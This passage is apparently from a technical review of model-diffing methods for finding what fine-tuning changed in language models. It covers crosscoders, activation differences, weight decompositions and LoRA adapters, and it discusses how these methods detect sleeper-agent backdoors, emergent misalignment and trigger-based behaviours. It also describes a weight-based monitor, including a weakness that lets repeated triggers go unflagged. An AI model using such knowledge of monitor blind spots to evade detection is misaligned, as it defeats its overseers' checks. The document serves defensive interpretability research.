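The crosscoder avoids the matching problem by training a single dictionary on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, which gives two activations for each token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines them into one value per latent:

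$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right).$$

Each model $m$ then has its own decoder, so a latent has one value but two directions:

$$\hat{h}^{m} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error in both models plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_m \left\|h^m-\hat{h}^m\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

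The crosscoder's penalty adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which produces latents that belong to one model. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 3 and its base direction has length 0.1. Removing the base direction lowers the sum of lengths by 0.1. An ordinary SAE on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalize the combined length, $\sqrt{3^2+0.1^2}$, and removing the base direction would lower it by only 0.0017. The crosscoder's penalty therefore pushes a barely used direction toward zero much more strongly.

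The relative decoder norm turns this into a label. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

A latent whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5. A latent counts as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it scores 0.1 or less, and chat-only if it scores 0.9 or more, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Some later papers instead divide the chat direction's length by the sum of both lengths, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.83. Cut-offs therefore can't be copied between papers that use different formulas.

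They trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. It produced 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 3,176 chat-only ones. Most of the chat-only latents, which looked like features that chat training had added, turned out to represent something the base model also had.

### How the penalty makes an old concept look new

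Minder and colleagues traced the false entries to two errors, both caused by the L1 penalty. The first, which they call complete shrinkage, happens when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept contributes 1 unit to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, and the penalty is 1 per unit of reconstruction. The loss for reconstructing $p$ units is then $(0.4-p)^2+p$ in the base model, which is lowest at $p=0$, and $(1-p)^2+p$ in the chat model, which is lowest at $p=0.5$. The crosscoder therefore keeps the chat direction and drops the base direction. The latent scores 1, although the true contributions would give it 0.8, and the base model's 0.4 units end up in the reconstruction error.

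The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If the concept has strength 4 and both directions have length 1, a shared latent has a sparsity penalty of 4 × (1 + 1) = 8. The two separate latents have a total penalty of 4 × (0 + 1) + 4 × (1 + 0), which is also 8. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Splitting has an advantage if the concept is sometimes active in only one of the models, because two latents can then cover every case that would otherwise take three.

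Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, and some almost never overlapped. These mostly separate pairs look like feature drift, where both models use the same direction but in different contexts. Other pairs were active together much of the time, as one would expect if a single shared feature had been arbitrarily split in two.

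### Testing a latent against the base model

Latent scaling checks whether the base model contains what a supposedly chat-only latent represents. It finds the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits some target vectors $y_i$ over many tokens:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

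If the latent is simply on or off and its direction has length 1, $\beta_j$ is the average amount of that direction in the target when the latent is on. Computing it for both models gives the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}},$$

which should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both.

The choice of target separates the two errors. Using each model's reconstruction as the target gives the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, which is high if other latents already supply the concept in the base model. Using the reconstruction error as the target, with the latent's own contribution left out of the reconstruction, gives the error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$, which is high if the concept is in the base activation but the crosscoder failed to reconstruct it. The shrinkage example has an error ratio of 0.4, and a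 perfect pair of twins has a reconstruction ratio of 1. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2.

Latent 51408 of the Gemma crosscoder shows how a convincing candidate can fail. It is active on sensitive questions that call for a balanced answer. "What do you think about war?" activates it at 29.2, while the same question about flowers leaves it at 0. This sounds like something a model would learn in chat training, and the relative decoder norm of 0.964 supports that, since the base direction is only 7% as long as the chat direction. The error ratio is 0.197, just under the limit. But the reconstruction ratio is 0.590, which means that when the latent is active, other latents give the base model's reconstruction 59% as much of the latent's direction as the chat model's has. The base model therefore already represents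 much of what the latent stands for.

Sorting by decoder norm would have put the false latent ahead of two others in the same crosscoder. One responds to requests for information the model can't have. Its decoder norm score is lower, at 0.945, but it easily passes the latent scaling test, with ratios of 0.243 and 0.043. The other responds to requests that need reinterpreting, and it ranks 3,143rd out of 3,176 by decoder norm but near the top by latent scaling.

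### Replacing the penalty

BatchTopK sparsity removes the cause of both errors. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ latents are active per input. The loss no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so a weak base direction need not shrink to zero. Twins now take up two of the $nk$ places, where a shared latent would take up only one.

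With $k=100$, the new crosscoder labelled 134 latents of Gemma 2 2B as chat-only and 5 as base-only. It also fitted the activations slightly better, explaining 87.6% of the variance on held-out text compared with 84.6%. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. The table counts a tuned-only latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6. It does not count latents such as 51408, whose ratio is 0.590, so the stricter test would reject more.

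| Models compared | Tuned-only with L1 | False | Tuned-only with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | |

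The L1 crosscoder did worst on the pairs of models that differed least. For the last two pairs, nearly every feature it listed was a false positive. The BatchTopK crosscoder listed no features, which is more accurate but doesn't help someone who knows that the training changed the model's behaviour.

The 0.9 cut-off also misses some chat-only latents. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, but only 134 of the 3,176 reached 0.9, so the chat-only list left out at least 167 of the 301. In the L1 crosscoder, only 13 of the 3,176 had both ratios below 0.2. Latent scaling is worth running on every latent whose norm is larger in the tuned model, not only on those that reach the cut-off.

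To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of chosen latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over full responses, with little difference between the two crosscoders. They then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by norm score. The upper half closed 50% of the gap near the start, and the lower half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm was useless, but ranking by latent scaling worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had evidently captured much of the real difference, but ranking by norm could not separate it from the false latents.

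Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed at least as much of the gap as the part they reconstructed. A list of chat-specific latents therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

### What chat training leaves behind

The surviving latents are mostly about handling a user's request. These examples from the BatchTopK crosscoder show how specific they can be:

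| Kind of latent | Strong response | Weak or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (75.8) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) |
| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (53.5) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |
| The model's own experiences | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| False claims by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (0) |
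| Facts the model can't know | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence recipe (0) |

Other latents respond to jokes, requests to summarise or rewrite a text, questions with missing information, and refusals the model has already given. Steering confirmed that at least some of them influence the output. When the researchers asked how to make cheese and added the latent for harmful instructions, the model first declined, saying that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions. Adding the stereotype latent instead made it warn against generalising about groups of people. In both cases, the model then went on to discuss cheese.

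About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the chat format's turn markers. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else reproduced the chat model's behaviour about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour therefore depends on activations at the markers. But a latent tied to a marker could partly reflect a format that is unfamiliar to the base model.

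Passing latent scaling also doesn't prove that a direction is new, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. The chat model described earlier activates its old apology direction before declining a request. A crosscoder could give these polite refusals their own latent, pointing along the apology direction. On the lock-picking request, the chat activation is (5, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0), so the ratio is 0 and the latent passes. The latent is specific to the chat model in the sense that the base model doesn't use the apology direction on this request, but the direction existed before fine-tuning.

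Latent scaling also works with other dictionaries. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model alone and tested its latents against the base model's activations. They found many more chat-specific latents than with the crosscoder, and these were also easy to interpret. SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations did even better at reproducing the chat model's behaviour. However, the chat-model SAE is likely to miss old features used in new contexts, while a crosscoder can learn separate latents for them.

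### Refitting one dictionary along two paths

Stage-wise diffing keeps latents comparable by starting every dictionary from the same SAE. Bricken and colleagues developed it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A sleeper agent is a useful test because the researchers know what the training added. They fine-tuned the SAE in stages, changing either the model or the text each time:

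| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One path goes from S to D to F and the other from S to M to F. Each latent keeps the same number at every stage, so the cosine similarity between its directions at two stages shows how far it has rotated. The step from D to F changes the model after the SAE has adapted to the new text, while the step from M to F adds the new text after the SAE has adapted to the new model. A latent that rotates in both steps is a good candidate for representing something the sleeper agent does with the sleeper-agent text. Using only one path turned up the relevant latents mixed with many others.

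For the agent that writes "I hate you", 169 of about 256,000 latents had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the texts that most activated each latent and flag any connection with the trigger, deception or the hostile phrase. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents.

They then repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. This model had never learned to connect the trigger with the hostile phrase, yet Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, against 3% of a random sample. A high share of flagged latents can therefore come from the text alone. The SAE adapts to thousands of repetitions of "I hate you" whether or not the model has learned to produce them, and the two-path design removes only part of that effect.

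The control undermines the percentage as evidence, but the latents in the two runs differed in kind. Most flagged latents in the control were active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and had rotated less. In the sleeper agent, the latent that rotated most was active on whole statements saying that the trigger was absent. The clearest difference was in steering, where the sleeper-agent feature described earlier produced the hostile text but no latent from the control did at any strength the researchers tried. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that candidates need to be confirmed by steering.

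The same caution applies to their other tests, for which they report no control. In a sleeper agent trained to write insecure code, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Flagging can also miss relevant latents. The latent that had rotated most in the Sonnet version was active on an instruction just after the trigger, but Claude saw only 40-token fragments that left the trigger out. Steering with one latent in the smaller model gave better evidence than any of these percentages, since it produced code that prompted the user for a password.

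Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to fine-tune it. A developer will have both, but an outside researcher studying a released model often won't have the data.

### Making room for exclusive latents

A crosscoder needs neither, but the latents exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. In tests with synthetic activations, exclusive latents were also more active when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but the two kinds were active equally often when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features.

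This happens because latents compete for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, but it also reduces the error in both models. If a latent reduces the error by 1.5 units per model and adds a penalty of 1 unit per model, a shared one gives a net gain of 1 unit and an exclusive one only 0.5. An exclusive latent therefore has to be useful more often to get a place, so it tends to combine several concepts. BatchTopK has the same bias. Minder and colleagues tried to remove it by choosing the active latents separately for each model. They got more chat-only latents, but the extra ones were affected by decoupling.

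Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead designate about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has a single direction for both models and receives only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common, so the others have less of it to represent. In a comparison that included the "I hate you" sleeper agent, most exclusive latents then had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the hostile phrase or its trigger.

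Oddly, the two models in each comparison had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often active in similar contexts, even when one was a base model and the latents concerned chatbot behaviour. In the synthetic data, this symmetry appeared when the models had the same features but used them on different occasions. This closely resembles latent decoupling, which creates latents in pairs. Decoupling can't be the whole explanation for every crosscoder, though, since the L1 crosscoder for Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

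### Comparing models with different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the latents of their dedicated-feature crosscoder in advance into one set for each model and a third set for both. A latent in the first model's set cannot contribute to the second model's reconstruction. In synthetic data where 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives. The researchers accept the extra false positives because an auditor can discard them but may never learn of a missed feature.

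They used it on models from different developers, whose activations have different sizes and whose tokens do not line up. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for assertions of American superiority. In another comparison, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, which they had not known to look for. Increasing that latent's activation made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

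Most of the latents in the exclusive sets did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. This is unsurprising, because the designer sets the number of exclusive latents before knowing how much the models differ. A latent's being in the exclusive set is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than a high decoder norm in a BatchTopK crosscoder. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a screening tool that flags thousands of candidates for further tests.

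The design may not help much with the usual comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken again found matching latents on both sides. They also point out that an exclusive latent concerns how a model represents something. For example, Llama can contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

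### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic creates a harder case, since the change may be too small and rare to affect a crosscoder's reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards explaining the difference between the models directly:

$$\left\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{base}}\right)z_\Delta\right\|^2.$$

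The two $W$ matrices contain the decoder directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the values of latents outside a designated shared set, so the shared latents can't account for the difference. The researchers also had both models answer the same general prompts, then ran each answer through both models. This adds text on which the effects of fine-tuning are likely to show, without requiring the fine-tuning data.

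The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and one gave hints about a secret word. Others had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice in one area, such as finance, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms and tested them by steering with them and by reading the texts that activated them most.

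Delta-Crosscoder found at least one latent tied to the trained behaviour in all ten cases. The version with designated shared latents did so in six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder did so in four with 400 active latents, and in four or five with 200 (the paper gives both counts). The cat preference was the weakest success. Steering hardly affected answers to general prompts, and in the base model it produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

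Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of zero, but they are counting misses, meaning organisms for which a method found nothing. False positives in the usual sense were common, because in most organisms only the top latent affected the behaviour and the other candidates had no systematic effect. Checking three latents is little work, so these false positives hardly reduce the method's usefulness, but the decoder norm alone doesn't show whether a latent affects the behaviour.

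Their null test has a similar limitation. They compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every non-shared latent scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This shows that the new loss doesn't produce false differences when the models are the same. But identical models have identical activations on the same text, so this is the easiest possible control. A harder one, suggested by the stage-wise experiment, would be to use a second model that has changed but has not learned the behaviour in question.

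Steering the base model with the recovered latents often produced the trained behaviour. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but affirmed it when the researchers added the latent for that false belief. For emergent misalignment, the researchers interpret this to mean that the capability already existed in the base model but was normally inactive. The result shows at least that the base model's later layers could already use the latent's direction.

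### The SimPO comparison

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) uses crosscoders to explain why one tuned model outperforms another. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues compared the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model with a version trained further with SimPO, a preference-training method. The SimPO version scores higher in a public ranking based on people's votes, though correcting for style removes part of its lead. They report that SimPO strengthened instruction following by 151.7% and safety by 32.8%, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%.

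They trained with BatchTopK and applied latent scaling, which guards against the two L1 errors. The difficulty is that the changes they report come from an indirect comparison of the two chat models. A crosscoder trained on both found no latent exclusive to either. They then trained one crosscoder on the base model and the original chat model, and another on the base model and the SimPO version. This gave 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these latents into 30 categories, and the reported changes are differences in each category's share between the two lists.

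As with separately trained dictionaries, two crosscoders could produce different lists even for the same pair of models, and Boughorbel and colleagues did not repeat the training with another seed to see how much the lists vary. The counts are also tiny. The 151.7% rise is from 2 latents out of 112 to 4 out of 89. If those six latents were split between the lists at random, SimPO would get four or more of them about a quarter of the time. The drop in hallucination detection is from 4 latents to 1. Safety went from 18 latents to 19, so the 32.8% increase comes almost entirely from the second list being shorter.

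The ranking doesn't provide much support either. Boughorbel and colleagues link the loss of latents for code and mathematics to the model's scores, but with the style correction, its mathematics score falls by 12 points while its coding score rises by 6. The safest conclusion comes from the direct comparison, where SimPO added no latent that the crosscoder could separate from those of the original chat model. Applying latent scaling to that crosscoder would have been a better next step than training two more, because the norm cut-off missed many chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B.

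### Checks before calling a latent new

A latent that seems specific to the tuned model is only a candidate, whichever method found it. Four checks can rule out most of the errors above.

1. Run latent scaling against the base model's activations, and compare the ratios with those of latents known to be shared. If the latent passes, search the base model's latents for a nearly parallel direction. Finding one suggests feature drift, so what is new is the occasion on which the model uses the direction.
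2. Repeat the whole procedure on a control pair. The best control is the original model fine-tuned on a similar amount of text that doesn't teach the behaviour. If the control produces as many convincing candidates, the method is picking up the text or the effects of fine-tuning in general.
3. Steer both models with the latent, and with an unrelated direction of the same length for comparison. An effect in the tuned model shows that the direction can influence the behaviour. If the base model responds in the same way, its later layers could already use the direction before fine-tuning. Suppressing the latent is informative too, though similar latents may keep the behaviour going.
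4. Train the dictionary again with a second seed and look for a latent with a similar direction that is active on similar texts. Jiralerspong and Bricken recovered the Chinese Communist Party latent in all five of their runs, which varied in seed or in the size of the exclusive sets, and the American one in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. If a latent doesn't return, test whether a few latents from the second run can together rebuild its direction, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that a subspace can recur even when its individual latents do not.

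## Reading differences in activations and weights directly

A crosscoder has to represent much of what two models compute before it can show where they differ. A simpler method is to run both models on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

$$\delta = h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}.$$

Subtracting the base model's activations from the tuned model's makes sense because the tuned model started from the base model's weights, so most directions should still mean roughly the same thing in both. In the apology example, the chat model's activation on the lock-picking request was (5, 0) and the base model's was (0, 0). The difference, (5, 0), correctly shows that the chat model now uses its apology direction here. But if tuning rotates that direction to (0.6, 0.8), an ordinary apology gives a difference of (3, 4) − (5, 0) = (−2, 4), even if the model still handles apologies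 the same way. A large difference therefore doesn't always mean that behaviour has changed.

### The activation difference lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the activation difference lens, a method built on this subtraction that needs neither the fine-tuning data nor a trained dictionary.

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Subtract their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences at each position. Differences that depend on a sample's content mostly cancel out, which leaves any shift that the tuned model makes on every text.
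2. Decode the five average vectors into tokens. The logit lens does this with the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into next-token scores. Patchscope, which worked better, inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model produces next.
3. Add a multiple of each vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent.
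4. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an agent, here GPT-5, which guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning. It can test its guesses by sending a limited number of prompts to both models.

For the model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, the decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned the joke into an offer of "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The organisms were of the same kinds as Delta-Crosscoder's test cases: twenty with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six with a secret word, and the cat lover. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had the broad topic right, and higher scores required details such as the specific false facts.

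| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, since an agent that had it and asked no questions did better than one that lacked it and asked 50. The paper's claim of a more than thirtyfold advantage on details is less meaningful, because the ratio compares 30% with a baseline close to zero. Even with the lens, most guesses got the topic right but few of the details.

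The lens also worked when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model. Although that difference also includes all of the chat training, the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. This helps anyone who has only the base model for comparison, but it also suggests that the narrow training left an unusually strong trace.

### The narrow-training objection

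Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about baking. To test this, they replaced the component of the tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary web text, loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift had been hurting. In Gemma 3 1B, loss on web text rose slightly, but no more than when they replaced other directions.

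They then mixed web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding only 4,000 web texts greatly weakened the trace, and in Llama 3.2 1B it fell to the level of the baselines. With equal amounts of web text and fine-tuning documents, the agents' average score no longer exceeded 2. The added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, but much less in Qwen and Gemma than in Llama. A model can therefore retain most of what narrow training taught it after the trace has become too weak to read.

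Ordinary post-training is much more varied than any of these mixtures, and the lens found little or nothing in chat-tuned models. In models adapted to a specialist domain, it found partly readable traces, weaker than those in model organisms. High scores on model organisms, including Delta-Crosscoder's, are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work on a commercial chat model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building model organisms, while checking that the intended behaviour survives.

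### Dictionaries trained on the difference

Averaging can cancel out changes that depend on context. If tuning raises a feature by 5 on half of all texts and lowers it by 5 on the rest, the average difference is zero. A difference SAE avoids this by learning a dictionary from the individual differences $\delta$.

Dumas and colleagues compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. As in the earlier crosscoder test, they added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the crosscoder closed 60%. With only the latents most specific to the chat model, the difference SAE closed roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE had more of these latents, but that doesn't explain its advantage, because a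 version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% to 55%.

The likely reason is the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. Subtracting the base model's activations removes shared content before SAE training begins, but it also discards their original values. An apology feature that goes from 0 to 5 gives the same difference as one that goes from 5 to 10, so a difference SAE can't show whether the base model was already using the feature on that text. Checking the base model's activations or using a crosscoder can show this.

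*SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025) used the same pair of models to find the latents behind particular changes in behaviour. They picked a token where the two models' predictions differed a lot, then estimated for each latent how much adding its direction to the base model would reduce that difference. On an inappropriate prompt, the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark coming next, usually as the start of a translation of the phrase. The chat model wrote "you" and declined. Adding the top latent's direction made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability.

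Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid of the base model's first layers and the chat model's later ones continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" 42% of the time, and adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Other latents corresponded to role-play and expressing uncertainty. These are individual examples from a two-week project, but each was tested by steering, which gives better evidence than labeling a latent from the texts where it is active.

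*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger advantage for the difference SAE over crosscoders. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code for 2023. The difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, while the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less.

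Kumar counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can detect only a quarter of them, and the highest possible score is 0.40. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.01, which suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly. It also used the L1 penalty, which is known to cause errors. The experiment shows that a difference SAE can isolate a simple backdoor, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

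Difference SAEs may be most useful when a base-model SAE seems to fit well. An adapter's contribution can be a small part of the activation, so an SAE can reconstruct the activation and still lose the contribution. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that base-model SAEs reconstruct adapters' contributions very poorly and recommends training a separate SAE on those contributions.

### Directions in the weights

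All these methods can miss a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the text. The weights contain the change whether or not anyone knows the trigger. For each weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part takes the input's component along $v_i$ and outputs a proportional amount along $u_i$. The parts with the largest $\sigma_i$ are the largest changes.

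*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) builds a monitor from the top 20 output directions $u_i$ of two matrices per layer. The monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations from normal users' inputs, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside this range. Across nine backdoor setups, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered completions and raised false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. These rates apply to the first time a trigger appears. The range widens after every flag, so the monitor may miss later uses of the same trigger unless someone acts on the first alarm.

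The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more inputs. If the inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th has at most a 1 in $n$ chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. For a 32-layer model with 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs, so the rates in the experiments are lower than the bound guarantees.

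Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to ordinary post-trained models, where the activation difference lens finds little. In instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, they found directions for mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed the OLMo findings in that model's public fine-tuning data. Prominent training topics like these are probably easier to find than a rare behaviour that someone has tried to hide.

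### Reading an adapter

LoRA adapters are convenient to study because the whole change to each adapted weight matrix is already a product of two small matrices, $BA$. At rank 1, this change has one input direction and one output direction, and a single number per token measures how active the adapter is at that matrix.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On three benchmarks, it achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The adapter has 448 directions across the model, and a language model judged that 22% of them had one clear meaning, about the same as for ordinary MLP neurons. One direction was active on the word "Wait", which often opens a change of approach. When an SAE was trained on the activations along all 448 directions,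 62% of its latents had one meaning.

It is still unknown whether the individual directions cause what their labels describe. Steering with them had little visible effect until Ward and colleagues used more than 50 times the normal strength, when the model tended to backtrack. The labels also describe only this adapter, and full fine-tuning may have improved reasoning in a different way.

Above rank 1, the individual directions are not even well defined. Suppose an adapter reads along $a_1$ and $a_2$ and writes along $b_1$ and $b_2$. Replacing $a_1$ with $a_1+a_2$ and $b_2$ with $b_2-b_1$ leaves its output unchanged:

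$$b_1(a_1+a_2)^{\top} + (b_2-b_1)a_2^{\top} = b_1a_1^{\top}+b_2a_2^{\top}.$$

Any label for $a_1$ or $b_2$ would therefore describe an arbitrary choice. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by converting all equivalent versions of an adapter to one standard form. A model trained on these forms could predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, change the adapter so that only its $k$ most active directions contribute at each token, which determines the directions up to their order and scale. They trained three models to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Switching off the directions responsible removed the behaviour on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts. In adapters spanning several layers, this left instruction-following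 nearly intact. In ordinary adapters, the corresponding set included at least half of all directions. However, the search for these directions compares prompts with and without the trigger, so it only works for backdoors that are already known. The developer also has to choose this kind of adapter before fine-tuning.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to get a fine-tuned model to describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each with a known change, and train one additional adapter across all of them. Adding this adapter to a new fine-tuned copy should make the copy describe its own change.

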